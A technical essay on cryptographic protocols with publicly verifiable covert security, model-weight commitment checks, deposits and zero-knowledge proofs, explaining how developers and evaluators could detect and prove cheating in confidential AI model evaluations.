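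For an AND gate, the developer encrypts four entries, one for each combination of input bits. The entry for 1 and 1 contains the output wire's key for 1, and the other three contain its key for 0. Each entry can be decrypted only with the matching pair of input keys, and the developer shuffles the entries. The evaluator holds one key for each input wire, so it can decrypt one entry in each gate. It continues through the circuit until it reaches the score, without learning which bits the intermediate keys represent.

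The developer can send the keys for its own weights directly, but the parties use oblivious transfer for the test items because the developer does not know their bits. For each bit, the developer offers both keys and the evaluator receives only the one it needs. If the evaluator received both, it could run the circuit on many different inputs and learn more about the weights.

A dishonest developer can garble the wrong program. It might build a circuit that outputs a score of 900 whatever the model answers, or one that hides part of a test item in the last digits of the score. The evaluator cannot see this, because every garbled circuit looks like a set of random strings.

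The developer can also mount a selective failure attack by tampering with the keys in the oblivious transfer. Suppose it offers the correct key for 0 and a useless string for 1. The session continues normally if the evaluator's bit is 0, but if the bit is 1, the evaluator cannot open the gate and stops. The developer learns the bit either way.

In the cut-and-choose technique, the developer makes ℓ garbled copies of the circuit and the evaluator inspects all but one to detect wrong circuits. The evaluator also splits each input bit into m random shares to make selective failure attacks risky, and the circuit first recombines them. With three shares, a 1 becomes shares with an odd number of 1s, such as 0, 1, 0 or 1, 1, 1, and a 0 becomes shares with an even number. Any two of the three shares are random bits, so a developer that wants the real bit has to risk an attack on all three.

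### The protocol step by step

The protocol, described here with three circuits and three shares, uses signed oblivious transfer, in which the evaluator receives the message it chose along with the developer's signature.

1. Both sides extend the circuit so that it accepts three shares for each bit of the test items. The evaluator splits its items into shares.
2. The developer chooses keys for three garbled circuits. For each share, the evaluator obtains the matching keys for all three circuits through one signed oblivious transfer.
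3. The developer sends the three garbled circuits and signs them.
4. The developer commits to both keys for each wire that will carry its weights, and signs the commitments. It puts each pair in random order, so that opening one commitment later does not show whether the key stands for 0 or 1.
5. The evaluator secretly decides which circuit to leave closed, say circuit 2.
6. The developer offers three packages through another signed oblivious transfer. Package 1 opens circuits 2 and 3 and contains the keys for running circuit 1 on the developer's weights. Packages 2 and 3 do the same with circuit 2 or circuit 3 left closed. The evaluator receives package 2.
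7. The evaluator inspects circuits 1 and 3. If it finds a fault, it runs Blame, publishes the certificate and declares the developer corrupted. Otherwise, it runs circuit 2 and obtains the score.

Opening a circuit shows both keys for every wire but not which one the developer would have used, so it does not reveal the weights. The evaluator stops without making an accusation if any signature is missing or invalid.

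The protocol prevents a malicious evaluator from learning the weights, but only deters the developer from stealing the test items. A certificate can therefore be issued only against the developer. If the weights are worth more than the items, the developer should build the circuits, as it does here. If the parties exchange roles, certificates can be issued only against the evaluator, and an evaluator that cheats without being caught could obtain the weights.

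### Signed oblivious transfer

In its simplest form, a signed oblivious transfer has two messages, m₀ and m₁. The sender supplies both, together with its signing key. The receiver supplies a choice b, which is 0 or 1, and obtains

m_b and Sig(b, m_b),

where Sig is the sender's signature. The sender does not learn b.

The developer therefore can't escape by quitting early, as it could with plain signatures. A developer with a rigged circuit has to submit all three packages before it can know which one the evaluator will receive. It can refuse, but then it gives up its chance to cheat. If it submits them and the evaluator inspects the rigged circuit, the evaluator already has the developer's signature on the evidence.

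The signed text has to include the evaluator's choice. Suppose circuit 2 is rigged and the developer puts package 2, which opens only circuits 1 and 3, in all three slots. An evaluator that asked for package 1 expects circuits 2 and 3, so it knows it received the wrong package. If the signature covers only the contents, the adjudicator sees a valid package 2 and cannot tell which package the evaluator requested. If the signature also covers the number 1, the developer has signed a reply to choice 1 that fails to open circuit 2, which is evidence against the developer.

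If the developer signed each package and put the signed packages into an ordinary oblivious transfer, it could attach a valid signature to the harmless package and none to the incriminating ones. An evaluator that picked an incriminating package would then have no usable evidence. Signed oblivious transfer therefore has to assure the evaluator that every signature on offer is valid, even though the evaluator receives only one. If any signature is invalid, the transfer fails regardless of which package the evaluator chose, so the failure does not reveal the choice.

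Building such a transfer is difficult because the developer must sign the evaluator's choice without learning it. Asharov and Orlandi have the developer sign the encrypted messages of the transfer. The evaluator can later reveal the random number it used, which shows the adjudicator what it chose and what it received. The construction must make it infeasible to decode the same messages in a second way, or a dishonest evaluator could make a proper reply look improper. The conference paper's section on this construction had a technical problem, which Asharov and Orlandi corrected in the full version, so anyone implementing the protocol should use that version.

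### Three certificates and what the adjudicator recomputes

Every certificate contains the identity of the accused, the type of violation, the incriminating messages and the accused party's signatures on them. Judgement first checks the signatures and outputs "none" if any is invalid. The next check depends on the type of violation.

To show that a circuit is wrong, the certificate contains one garbled circuit and the random values the developer claimed to have used to make it. Garbling the same program with the same random values always produces the same circuit. The adjudicator therefore garbles the agreed program with the claimed values and compares the result with the circuit in the certificate. If the two differ, the developer signed a false opening.

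For a wrong decommitment, the certificate contains a commitment c, a key x and a random value r. The developer signed c in step 4, and later signed x and r as its opening. The adjudicator recomputes the commitment from x and r, and finds the developer guilty if the result differs from c.

For a selective attack on the evaluator's inputs, the certificate contains a signed garbled circuit and two signed keys for one of its input gates. The adjudicator tries to open the gate with them. If the keys do not work, the developer supplied at least one bad key. The certificate may reveal the shares for those two keys, but each bit has three shares, and nobody can learn anything about the real bit from only two of them.

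Accountability holds because in each case the adjudicator repeats the check that the evaluator already made. Defamation-freeness holds because an honest developer never signs a wrong circuit, a false opening or a bad key, so an accuser would have to forge its signature. The evaluator also does not need to reveal a long-term decryption key. Having to reveal one was the weak point in the example with encrypted challenges.

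This argument works only if each signed key is labeled with its circuit and wire, as well as the session and the parties. Otherwise, a dishonest evaluator could take a valid key for wire 17, present it with the gate for wire 18, and use the gate's failure to open as false proof of a selective attack.

The certificates also differ greatly in size. A certificate for a wrong decommitment contains a few short strings and signatures, perhaps a kilobyte in total. In the 2012 protocol, the other two types contain an entire garbled circuit. Asharov and Orlandi describe a certificate as a small piece of evidence, which is true for a small program but not for a large AI model.

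### How often the protocol detects cheating

The guaranteed detection rate is

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)).

The first factor comes from cut-and-choose. If the developer rigs one of ℓ circuits, it escapes only when the evaluator leaves that circuit closed, which has a chance of 1/ℓ. The second factor comes from the shares. A developer that tries to learn an input bit by tampering with keys has to guess correctly about m − 1 random bits to avoid detection. With ℓ = 3 and m = 3,

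ε = (2/3) × (3/4) = 1/2.

Other choices give these rates:

| Circuits (ℓ) | Shares per bit (m) | Detection rate (ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 10 | 90% |

Asharov and Orlandi describe their protocol as roughly 1/ε times slower than one for semi-honest parties, where ε is the detection rate. This cannot hold at high detection rates, because their formula keeps ε below 1 − 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of circuits, no matter how many shares are used. Any rate of 90 percent or more therefore requires more than ten circuits, and 99 percent requires more than 100.

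The shares also add work, because each share of each input bit needs an oblivious transfer. If the 1,000 test items average 1,000 characters at eight bits each, they contain 8 million bits. With three shares per bit, the parties need 24 million signed oblivious transfers.

The circuit is a greater obstacle. Consider a model that uses all of its 100 billion parameters for each word it processes. As a rough guess, suppose each parameter requires one multiplication, and each multiplication takes 100 encrypted gates of 32 bytes. A single garbled copy of the computation for one word would then occupy

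100 billion × 100 × 32 bytes = 320 terabytes.

Three copies would take nearly a petabyte. In this form the protocol might suit a small model, or a limited step such as grading answers against a secret key, but not a full test of a frontier model. Later protocols produce certificates more efficiently. In *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin describe general ways to add certificates to protocols that are secure only against semi-honest parties.

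### How much detection is enough

A party that cheats receives F, its payoff for detected cheating, with probability ε, and otherwise C, its payoff for successful cheating. Its expected payoff is lower than H, the payoff for honesty, when ε > (C − H) / (C − F), which is the earlier condition.

Suppose honesty pays 0 and successful cheating pays 10. If only the other party learns of a detected attempt, the cheater loses 5, for instance because its partner ends their cooperation. The protocol then needs

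ε > 10 / (10 + 5) = 67%.

If the victim can publish a certificate and the cheater loses 90, the protocol needs only

ε > 10 / (10 + 90) = 10%.

In the private case, the parties need at least four circuits, because with three, ε stays below two-thirds however many shares the evaluator uses. In the public case, two circuits and two shares are enough. Certificates halve the number of circuits in this example, and Asharov and Orlandi expect such reductions to outweigh the small overhead of the extra signatures.

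The saving depends entirely on the assumed loss of 90. Asharov and Orlandi believe that public humiliation or legal consequences would deter cheating far more than private detection would, but they do not measure this. A company can lose customers, and courts can order it to pay, but a state may face neither threat. Its allies may dismiss the certificate as part of a technical dispute, its press may not report it, and there may be no court with the power to penalize it.

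If exposure costs a state only 10, the threshold rises to

10 / (10 + 10) = 50%.

Three circuits and three shares give a detection rate of exactly 50 percent, which leaves the state indifferent between honesty and cheating, so the parties need slightly more. A fourth share raises the rate to 58 percent. If the prize is larger, say 100, the threshold becomes 100 / 110, or 91 percent, and the parties need at least 12 circuits. A government that has already decided to leave the agreement may lose nothing if it is exposed. The threshold is then 100 percent, and a protocol that sometimes misses cheating cannot deter it.

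The chance of catching a developer also depends on the kind of cheating. Suppose the parties divide the evaluation into 20 sessions, and a developer has to falsify all of them to obtain the score it wants. Even with ε = 10%, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. But a developer that wants to steal one especially valuable test item has to cheat only once, and it goes undetected 90 percent of the time.

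A certificate may still be useful to governments that do not fear embarrassment. It identifies the key that signed the faulty message, so investigators know which side the fault came from. If a disloyal employee or an intruder cheated without orders from either government, the innocent side does not have to search its own staff. However, the accused government can invent a disloyal employee to blame, and the certificate cannot disprove that claim.

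### Protocols that meet the definition without certificates

Any protocol that is secure against malicious parties also satisfies the PVC definition. Cheating succeeds with at most negligible probability, so a malicious party can only make the session stop. Asharov and Orlandi point out that Blame then never has to run, and Judgement can output "none" for every certificate. The protocol is accountable because no honest party ever declares the other corrupted, and it is defamation-free because Judgement never outputs a party's name.

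This is reasonable for secrecy, since preventing a theft is better than proving it afterwards, but it gives an adjudicator no evidence. A party could attempt to cheat in every session, and the honest side would have only aborted runs to show. An agreement that required only "PVC security" could therefore result in software that never issues a certificate. Drafters who want evidence have to specify which violations must produce it.

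### False inputs

The definition also uses "cheating" in a narrow sense. For Aumann and Lindell, a party successfully cheats only if it achieves something that would be impossible with the trusted party. In their example, a party that uses pseudorandom numbers where the protocol calls for truly random ones departs from the instructions but does not cheat, because it gains nothing that it couldn't have gained with the trusted party.

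The trusted party also accepts any input, including the weights of a weaker model. In the real protocol, a developer can swap the model by garbling every circuit correctly, opening every commitment honestly and supplying valid keys that encode the wrong weights. All of the evaluator's checks succeed, so the evaluator has no reason to run Blame. Increasing ε to 99 percent would not help detect the swap, because ε is the chance of detecting a protocol violation and this developer has followed the protocol.

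An evaluator that enters different test items from those it committed to is equally safe. Only the evaluator obtains the score in this protocol, so it can also report 540 instead of 620 without breaking any step. A PVC certificate from the 2012 protocol therefore addresses the fifth of the five ways to cheat described at the beginning, deviating from the protocol to read the other side's secret, but only when the developer does it. It also catches a developer that falsifies the score by building a wrong circuit.

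A PVC certificate cannot expose a party that follows the protocol on a false input unless the protocol also enforces that inputs match their commitments, as Agrawal and colleagues' protocol does.

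## Cheaper, multiparty and commitment-checking versions of the certificate

The 2012 protocol would need 24 million signed oblivious transfers for 1,000 test items, and all of them use public-key cryptography, which is much slower than the hashing and encryption in the rest of the protocol. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (Kolesnikov and Malozemoff, 2015) removed most of this slow computation. It adapted oblivious transfer extension, which lets two parties carry out very many transfers with only a few public-key operations, so that it also produces signed evidence. Compared with the best covert protocol of that kind without certificates, the new protocol adds four signatures and requires the parties to exchange a somewhat larger table of bits. Kolesnikov and Malozemoff estimate that it outperforms the 2012 protocol by up to orders of magnitude.

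### Replaying a session from its seeds

Most later protocols don't use signed oblivious transfer. Each party derives all its random choices from a seed, a short random string that a fixed algorithm expands into as many random-looking bits as the party needs. The seed, the program, the party's input and the messages it receives then determine everything an honest party sends. Anyone who learns the seed and the input can rerun that party's side of the session and compare the result with the signed transcript.

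Hong and colleagues applied this to garbled circuits in 2019, as Liu, Lai and colleagues describe in *Robust Publicly Verifiable Covert Security*. The developer makes, say, ten circuits from ten seeds. The evaluator obtains nine of the seeds through ordinary oblivious transfer, so the developer does not know which circuit will go unchecked, and the developer signs the transcript for all ten. The evaluator then regenerates the nine circuits. If one is wrong, it publishes the signed messages and opens a commitment to its own seed, so that a judge can repeat the comparison. Ten circuits give a detection rate of 90 percent. At a rate of 50 percent, the protocol adds only 20 to 40 percent overhead compared with the best garbled-circuit protocols for semi-honest parties.

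Damgård and colleagues turned the idea into two compilers, which are general methods for converting a semi-honest protocol into one with certificates. The simpler one works for protocols in which neither party has a private input.

1. The parties prepare k copies of the protocol, and each party has a seed for every copy.
2. Each party secretly chooses fewer than half of the copies to check and obtains the other party's seeds for them through oblivious transfer.
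3. They run all k copies, then sign the transcripts of the copies and of the oblivious transfers.
4. Each party replays the copies it chose. If it finds no cheating, both use a copy that neither has checked.

A party that finds cheating publishes the signed transcripts and the random numbers it used in the oblivious transfer. The judge uses these to recover the cheater's seed and replay the faulty copy. The replay takes about as much work as the original run. Unlike the 2012 protocol, this one lets each side obtain a certificate against the other, but it detects cheating less often. With ten copies, each party can check four, and so catches a cheater only 40 percent of the time.

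A protocol without private inputs can still be useful in a confidential evaluation, because many secure computations begin with one. In this preprocessing phase, the parties generate matching random values, which they later use to compute quickly on their real inputs. A common design protects the preprocessing with certificates and the later phase with full malicious security. In an evaluation with this design, certificates would cover only the work done before the weights and test items enter the computation.

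### Virtual parties

Damgård and colleagues' other compiler allows private inputs. The developer splits its weights into m shares, one for each of m virtual parties, so that nobody can learn anything about the weights without all m shares. The evaluator does the same with its test items. The 2m virtual parties then run a semi-honest protocol, with the two real parties sending messages for them.

Each side secretly receives the seeds and input shares of t of the other side's m virtual parties and recomputes the messages they should send. A cheating developer must act through at least one of its virtual parties, which the evaluator is checking with probability t/m. If m is 10 and t is 9, the detection rate is 90 percent. The weights stay hidden because the evaluator always lacks at least one share. However, the semi-honest protocol must now connect 20 parties instead of two and stay secure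 even if 19 of them pool their information.

The compiler has the virtual parties compute random-looking shares of the score, which they combine at the end. If they computed the score directly, a semi-honest protocol could reveal it one bit at a time, and a developer could wait for the first bits and cheat only if it disliked them. Messages between two of the developer's virtual parties pass through the evaluator in encrypted form, and the evaluator can read them only if it is checking one of the two.

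### Several parties and separate choices

An international evaluation may involve more than two secrets, for example if four states each contribute test items for a fifth state's model. If each party separately chooses which copies to check, together they may check every copy and leave none to use. Preventing this with n parties and t copies means that each party can check at most (t − 1)/n copies, which limits the detection rate to about (t − 1)/(nt).

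*Generic Compiler for Publicly Verifiable Covert Multi-Party Computation* (Faust, Hazay and colleagues) has all parties check the same t − 1 of the t copies, so the rate is (t − 1)/t for any number of parties. With four copies and five parties, the formulas give 75 percent for a shared choice and 15 percent for separate choices. The 15 percent is only theoretical, because each party would have to check three-fifths of a copy. Five parties that choose separately need at least six copies for each to check one.

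| Parties | Copies | Detection, shared choice | Detection, separate choices | Expected runs for separate choices to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 90% | 40% | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 75% | 25% | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 90% | 30% | 100 |
| 5 | 6 | 83% | 17% | 1,296 |

The last column assumes that each party checks all copies but one and that everyone starts again whenever no copy remains unchecked. With five parties and six copies, a copy remains unchecked only if the other four parties all leave out the same copy as the first, which has a chance of 1/6⁴, or one in 1,296. Dishonest parties can also force endless restarts by how they choose their copies.

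### Time-lock puzzles

If the parties toss a joint coin to decide which copies to open, the early-exit problem returns, because a cheater that sees the result first can disconnect before it hands over its seeds. Faust and colleagues prevent this with a time-lock puzzle, an encrypted message that anyone can open, but only after a long calculation that more computers cannot speed up.

1. Each party commits to its secret part of a seed for every copy. The parties add a public part, so that nobody fully controls its own randomness.
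2. They run all the copies and send every message to everyone.
3. A small computation with full malicious security picks the copy that will stay closed. It locks this choice and the seeds for all other copies in a puzzle.
4. Every party signs the puzzle, the commitments and the transcripts.
5. The small computation reveals the contents of the puzzle. If a party disconnects to stop it, the others solve the puzzle themselves.

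A cheater can still refuse to sign in step 4, but it does not yet know whether the others will catch it. Quitting after step 4 does not help it, because the honest parties already have its signature and can recover its seeds without it. The puzzle only has to stay unsolved for two rounds of communication, so it can be fairly short, and nobody has to solve it if everyone cooperates.

The judge does not have to solve it either, because whoever does can attach a proof of the solution that is quick to check. In most cases, the judge then opens the committed seeds, replays the copy and looks for the first party that departed from the protocol. With five copies, the detection rate is 80 percent and the protocol takes about five times as much computation as a single copy. Sending every message to every party also multiplies the traffic by n − 1.

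The puzzle relies on a large number whose prime factors must remain unknown to everyone, because anyone who knew them could open the puzzle at once. A state that had generated the number itself could check before signing which copy would stay closed, and then leave whenever it was about to be caught. Faust and colleagues suggest that the parties generate the number jointly in a one-time secure computation, similar to the ceremony that the cryptocurrency Zcash used.

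*Multiparty Computation with Covert Security and Public Verifiability* (Scholl, Simkin and Siniscalchi, 2022) presents a similar method, developed at the same time. Each party makes its own puzzle, which keeps the jointly secure computation smaller, and the parties broadcast only hashes of the messages. The judge must do more work because it solves one puzzle per party. Scholl and colleagues estimate that a detection rate of two-thirds requires roughly three times the resources of the semi-honest protocol.

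They also found that an older multiparty covert protocol could blame the wrong party. Suppose a hostile state sends a malformed message to an honest laboratory. The laboratory follows the protocol, but its next message depends on the malformed one, so it differs from what a replay predicts. A third party that checks only its own incoming messages would accuse the laboratory. A judge that replays a multiparty session therefore has to find the first deviation, rather than convict any party whose message differs from the replay.

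### Exits that nobody can prove

None of this lets the victim prove that a party left. In Scholl and colleagues' protocol with certificates, a party can disconnect before signing without being accused. They say a public proof of an exit may have to show that some party did not send a message, which seems to require publishing the entire transcript and would add a large overhead. Their separate protocol lets the participants agree among themselves on who left, but not prove it to an outsider.

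This is probably the right choice for AI evaluations, where the agreement can instead limit how many sessions a party may abandon before it forfeits.

### Limiting an undetected cheater to one bit

According to Liu and colleagues, raising the detection rate from 90 to 99 percent takes about ten times the resources per session. They propose instead to limit what an undetected cheater gains. In their protocol, such a cheater learns at most one additional bit of the other side's input and cannot change the result.

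The protocol runs the computation twice, once with a circuit that the developer builds and the evaluator runs, and once with the roles swapped. A secure comparison then checks whether the two outputs agree. A developer that rigs its own circuit cannot affect the output of the evaluator's circuit, so it can learn only whether the comparison succeeds.

Doing this with two separate covert protocols would double the work, but the two directions can share most of their circuits. For a detection rate of 90 percent, the parties jointly create 11 seeds. Each party learns ten of them, and nine are known to both. Each party builds ten circuits, checks nine of the other's circuits against its own copies, and runs the tenth, whose seed it does not know. This takes 22 circuit generations and evaluations in total, compared with 20 in Hong and colleagues' protocol. Time-lock puzzles again keep a cheater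 from leaving once it sees which circuits the other party can check.

One bit per attempt is almost useless to a thief of model weights, but it may be more useful to someone who wants to know about the test, because the cheater can choose which bit it learns. A developer could rig a circuit to give a wrong score only if the test contains a particular question about a pathogen. If the comparison fails, the question is in the test. The evaluator then knows that the developer cheated, but it cannot prove this unless it happened to check the rigged circuit.

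### Checking that the right model went in

All the protocols so far would accept the weights of a weaker model. The obvious remedy is to hash the weights inside the protected computation and compare the result with the published commitment. The work in such computations is usually measured in AND gates, and SHA-3, another standard hash function, needs about 35 of them for each bit of the weights. Agrawal and colleagues argue that such a strong hash is unnecessary for a protocol that may miss half of all cheating anyway, and their check needs only about half a gate per bit.

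The check uses a long list of public masks, which are random-looking strings of up to 1,024 bits. Neither party should be able to choose them to its advantage.

1. Before the evaluation, the developer divides its weights into blocks as long as the masks. For each of 34,080 masks, it reduces every block to one bit and hashes all these bits together with a salt. It signs the list of 34,080 hashes, which is its commitment.
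2. During the session, the evaluator secretly picks one mask, say number 20,117. The protected computation runs the test and also computes the hash for this mask from the weights that the developer entered. The developer signs the result in a form that hides the number of the mask.
3. The evaluator compares the signed hash with entry 20,117 on the list. If they differ, the developer entered weights other than those it committed to.

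To reduce a block to one bit, the developer first combines it with the mask by XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. The developer then splits the result into pairs of neighboring bits, applies AND to each pair, and combines the outputs by XOR. For example, with the block 1011 and the mask 0110, the first XOR gives 1101, the two ANDs give 1 and 0, and the final bit is 1. If the developer changes the block to 1001, the same steps give 1111, then 1 and 1, then 0, so this mask exposes the change. The mask 0001 gives 0 for both blocks, so it misses the change. Any change to a block shows up under half of all possible masks, and the developer doesn't know which mask the evaluator picked.

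Because the list contains only a small sample of the possible masks, Agrawal and colleagues guarantee a detection rate of 3/8 instead of 1/2. The guarantee holds even if the developer changes only one block, and changing more blocks can only raise the rate. To show why small changes matter, they altered one parameter of a model trained to make fair predictions, and the model became unfair and more accurate.

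The rate falls to 3/16 if the developer may have falsified the list itself. It could fill half the entries with hashes of the model it sells and the other half with hashes of the weaker one, so that each model matches part of the list. Checking several masks in one session raises the rate. Reaching about 90 percent takes five masks with an honest list and 12 with a falsified one, which means five and 12 times the work. The surrounding protocol must also reach 90 percent, since the developer would otherwise attack the computation instead.

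The certificate is the signed list and the signed hash. The judge verifies two signatures and compares two short strings, without replaying anything or solving a puzzle. The salt keeps the judge from learning about the weights. This is essentially a proof from two conflicting signatures, and it finally covers the case of a swapped model.

An honest developer has to use a new signing key for each commitment. If it signed the lists for two models with the same key, a dishonest evaluator could combine one model's list with the other's signed hash to produce a false certificate. The developer can link each new key to its registered identity by signing that key with its main key.

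There is also a loophole if the developer receives an output of its own. It can, without risk, enter any model, read the output and disconnect before signing the hash. Agrawal and colleagues suggest withholding the developer's output until the check is complete. If only the evaluator receives the score, the developer gains little by disconnecting, because the session ends without a valid score.

The method would also catch an evaluator that changes its test items, if the evaluator commits to them and the protocol can issue certificates against the evaluator. Agrawal and colleagues' check of about 4 million bits took 2.7 seconds, so checking 1,000 items of 1,000 characters each, which is 8 million bits, should take five or six seconds.

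Weights take longer to check. The largest input Agrawal and colleagues measured was 2³⁰ bits, enough for 67 million weights at 16 bits each. On two rented servers in the same region, checking one mask took 590.7 seconds and 34 gigabytes of traffic. They estimate that SHA-3 would have taken almost ten hours and 1.2 terabytes. Preparing the commitment took another 5.9 hours, but the developer does this only once per model and can divide the work among many processors. The commitment takes up 1.09 megabytes and would not grow with a larger model.

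### Deposits that a cheater forfeits

*Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021), which works out what a cheater stands to gain, notes that a certificate by itself does not punish anyone. Public disgrace may not suffice either, especially on the internet, where a cheater can return under a new name. In *Financially Backed Covert Security*, Faust, Hazay and colleagues therefore require every party to pay a deposit before the session. Except with negligible probability, at least one cheater must lose its deposit if an honest party detects cheating, and an honest party must never lose its own.

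The judge is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds the deposits and pays them out according to fixed rules. Users pay for every step it computes, so replaying a whole session would be too expensive. In some versions, the parties sign commitments to their internal state after each round, and the contract recomputes only the disputed message. If there is no shared transcript, the accuser and the accused each put their version of all the messages in a Merkle tree. A search through the two trees finds the first message that differs, and the contract recomputes it from the earlier messages that both parties accept.

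A similar search can narrow the dispute to a single gate. Each search step roughly halves the part still in dispute, so about 40 steps are enough for a trillion gates. For three parties and ten rounds, Faust and colleagues calculate that the most expensive dispute would cost $239 in fees with ten gates per protocol step and $828 with a trillion, at August 2021 prices. These figures cover only the judge's work, and nobody ran a protocol of that size.

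Two governments would hardly leave such a decision to a cryptocurrency, but a bank or treaty organization could hold the deposits under the same rules. The parties could then calculate how large the deposits must be. If honesty pays nothing and successful cheating pays C, the deposit must exceed

C × (1 − ε) / ε,

where ε is the detection rate. At 90 percent, this is one-ninth of C. To protect weights worth $9 billion to a thief, the developer would have to insist on a deposit of more than $1 billion from the evaluator, which no small testing institute could pay.

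With automatic penalties, a party that does not answer in time during an interactive dispute also loses its deposit, even if it did not cheat and only lost its connection. An agreement between states would therefore need long deadlines and a way to appeal.

### How large a computation these protocols can handle

The check of 2³⁰ bits appears to be the largest PVC computation that anyone has measured. It used 539 million AND gates and ran at a detection rate of 50 percent for cheating in the computation itself. By the earlier rough estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 10 trillion gates for each word, or about 18,500 times as many. At the measured speed,

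18,500 × 590.7 seconds ≈ 126 days

for a single word. Reading 1,000 test items of 200 words each would take roughly 70,000 years. Better hardware and programs could shorten this greatly and still leave it far out of reach.

Checking the commitment is much easier than running the model. At 16 bits each, the same model's weights take up 1.6 trillion bits, about 1,500 times the largest measured input. One mask would take around ten days and 51 terabytes of traffic, which is slow but possible. However, the check covers only the weights entered into the protected computation. If the parties run the model elsewhere because the protected computation is too slow, the developer can enter the right weights for the check and use others for the test.

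Zero-knowledge proofs are now closer to handling models of practical size. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) cites a system that proves an output of a 13-billion-parameter language model in less than 15 minutes.

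## Zero-knowledge proofs that a rule was broken

An evaluator may have evidence that it cannot show without revealing its test items, such as a forbidden answer from the developer's model to a secret item. A zero-knowledge proof lets it prove that it has this evidence without revealing it.

### The relation for a forbidden answer

The statement is the public claim, and the witness is the secret data that makes it true. The relation is a program that checks the witness against the statement and outputs yes or no. Both sides have to agree on this program before the evaluation, because a proof shows only that the program would output yes.

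Suppose the developer has promised that its model refuses certain questions. The evaluator labels each of its 1,000 items "refuse" or "answer" and commits to the items and labels with one Merkle root. The published rule requires a fixed refusal message for every item labeled "refuse". After the session, the evaluator wants to prove that it holds an item under the committed root and a developer-signed answer to that item, and that together they break the published rule.

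- **Public:** the root, the developer's registered key, the session's identifier and the rule.
- **Hidden:** the item with its label and salt, the ten neighboring hashes, the answer with its salt, and the developer's signature.

The relation outputs yes if three checks succeed:

1. **Merkle path:** hashing the item with its label and salt, and then with the neighboring hashes, gives the committed root.
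2. **Signature:** the developer's signature is valid for a message that contains the session's identifier, the salted hash of this item and the salted hash of this answer.
3. **Rule:** the label is "refuse" and the answer is not the refusal message.

The signed message must tie the answer to the item. Otherwise, the evaluator could pair an item labeled "refuse" with a proper answer to a harmless question. The developer cannot read the items, so it signs hashes, which must come from the protected computation that runs the test. If the evaluator supplied the hashes, it could get a signature on an answer that the model never gave.

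A proof system is sound if no cheating prover can make a valid proof of a false statement, as *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) explains. Soundness alone would not protect the developer, because for every message some string passes the signature check, even if the developer never signed the message. The string is infeasible to find, but the statement "such a signature exists" is true for any accusation. The evaluator therefore needs a proof of knowledge, which shows that the prover holds the witness.

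### Proofs of software vulnerabilities

The closest working precedent comes from computer security. An analyst who finds a flaw in widely used software can publish it, which endangers users, or tell only the vendor, which may ignore it. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) lets the analyst prove that the flaw exists without revealing where it is or how to trigger it. The program is public, and the secret witness is an input that makes it fail.

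They tested their system on old versions of three programs with known flaws, using a computer with 128 processor cores.

| Program | Size (instructions) | Steps in the proof | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, a video tool | 24,000 | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 340,000 | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

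An earlier system on which they built had handled only programs with fewer than 1,200 instructions.

The OpenSSL flaw, known as Heartbleed, let an attacker read passwords from a server's memory. A client could ask the server to repeat a short text but claim that the text was much longer, and the server would send back whatever lay next to it in memory. The proof shows that one user's password reaches another user's connection within 1.3 million steps. It leaves out the repeat request but reveals an upper limit on the request's length.

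Cuéllar and colleagues had to define a leak strictly. Ordinary security tools track secret data through a program and warn if it might reach an output. They would flag a function that reads a secret but always returns "true", even though it leaks nothing. A programmer can tolerate false alarms, but a proof that a program *may* leak is useless as an accusation. Their relation outputs yes only if the program does leak, so it misses some real leaks. The relation for an AI evaluation should also risk missing violations rather than risk false accusations, because a missed violation leaves the accuser unable to prove one case, while a loose rule would let accusers convict honest developers.

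Someone also has to check the relation. For OpenSSL, the researchers marked by hand which data were secret and where those data must not go, and they wanted a verifier to be able to confirm the marks by inspection. An adjudicator should likewise inspect the three checks above. If the program left out the session's identifier, for example, the evaluator could use an answer from a rehearsal.

### Size and time for the running example

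The relation for a forbidden answer is much smaller than any of these programs. At SHA-3's 35 gates per bit, hashing a 1,000-character item and a 1,000-character answer takes roughly 560,000 gates altogether. Each of the ten steps up the Merkle tree adds about 38,000, so the total is about 950,000 gates, not counting the signature. Cuéllar and colleagues' proof for GRIT handled about 120,000 gates per second and exchanged about 32 bytes per gate. At those rates, the evaluator's proof would take about 8 seconds and exchange about 30 megabytes of data.

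Checking a signature inside the proof can take more computation than all the hashing, depending on the signature scheme. The evaluator can avoid this by showing the adjudicator the signed outline of the session, which contains only salted hashes, and proving the rest in zero knowledge. The adjudicator then learns which message contained the forbidden answer, but not the message's text.

Cuéllar and colleagues' protocol is interactive, so it convinces only a verifier that takes part. The evaluator needs a non-interactive proof to produce a file that an adjudicator can store and recheck. The shortest common kind is about 200 bytes, but it usually depends on a setup whose secret values someone must destroy. Anyone who kept them could forge proofs of false accusations. Proofs built from hash functions have no such secret and are typically tens or hundreds of kilobytes. According to *Revealing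 Semantic Gaps*, the verifier can check a short proof in milliseconds even if the original computation took hours.

A short proof does not necessarily hide anything. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) discusses proofs that someone can steal money from a smart contract. These proofs reveal only short hashes of the system's state before and after the theft, and keep the transactions that cause it secret. The survey warns that this secrecy requires a proof with the zero-knowledge property, which a short proof may lack. The same warning applies to an evaluator that buys off-the-shelf proving software.

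### Rules that need a person's judgment

The example has a weakness, because the evaluator wrote the labels. It could label "What is the capital of France?" as "refuse", commit to it, and then truthfully prove that the model broke the rule by answering. The adjudicator cannot see the item, so it would convict an honest developer. Deciding whether a question is dangerous may require a biologist's judgment, which a proof cannot run as a program.

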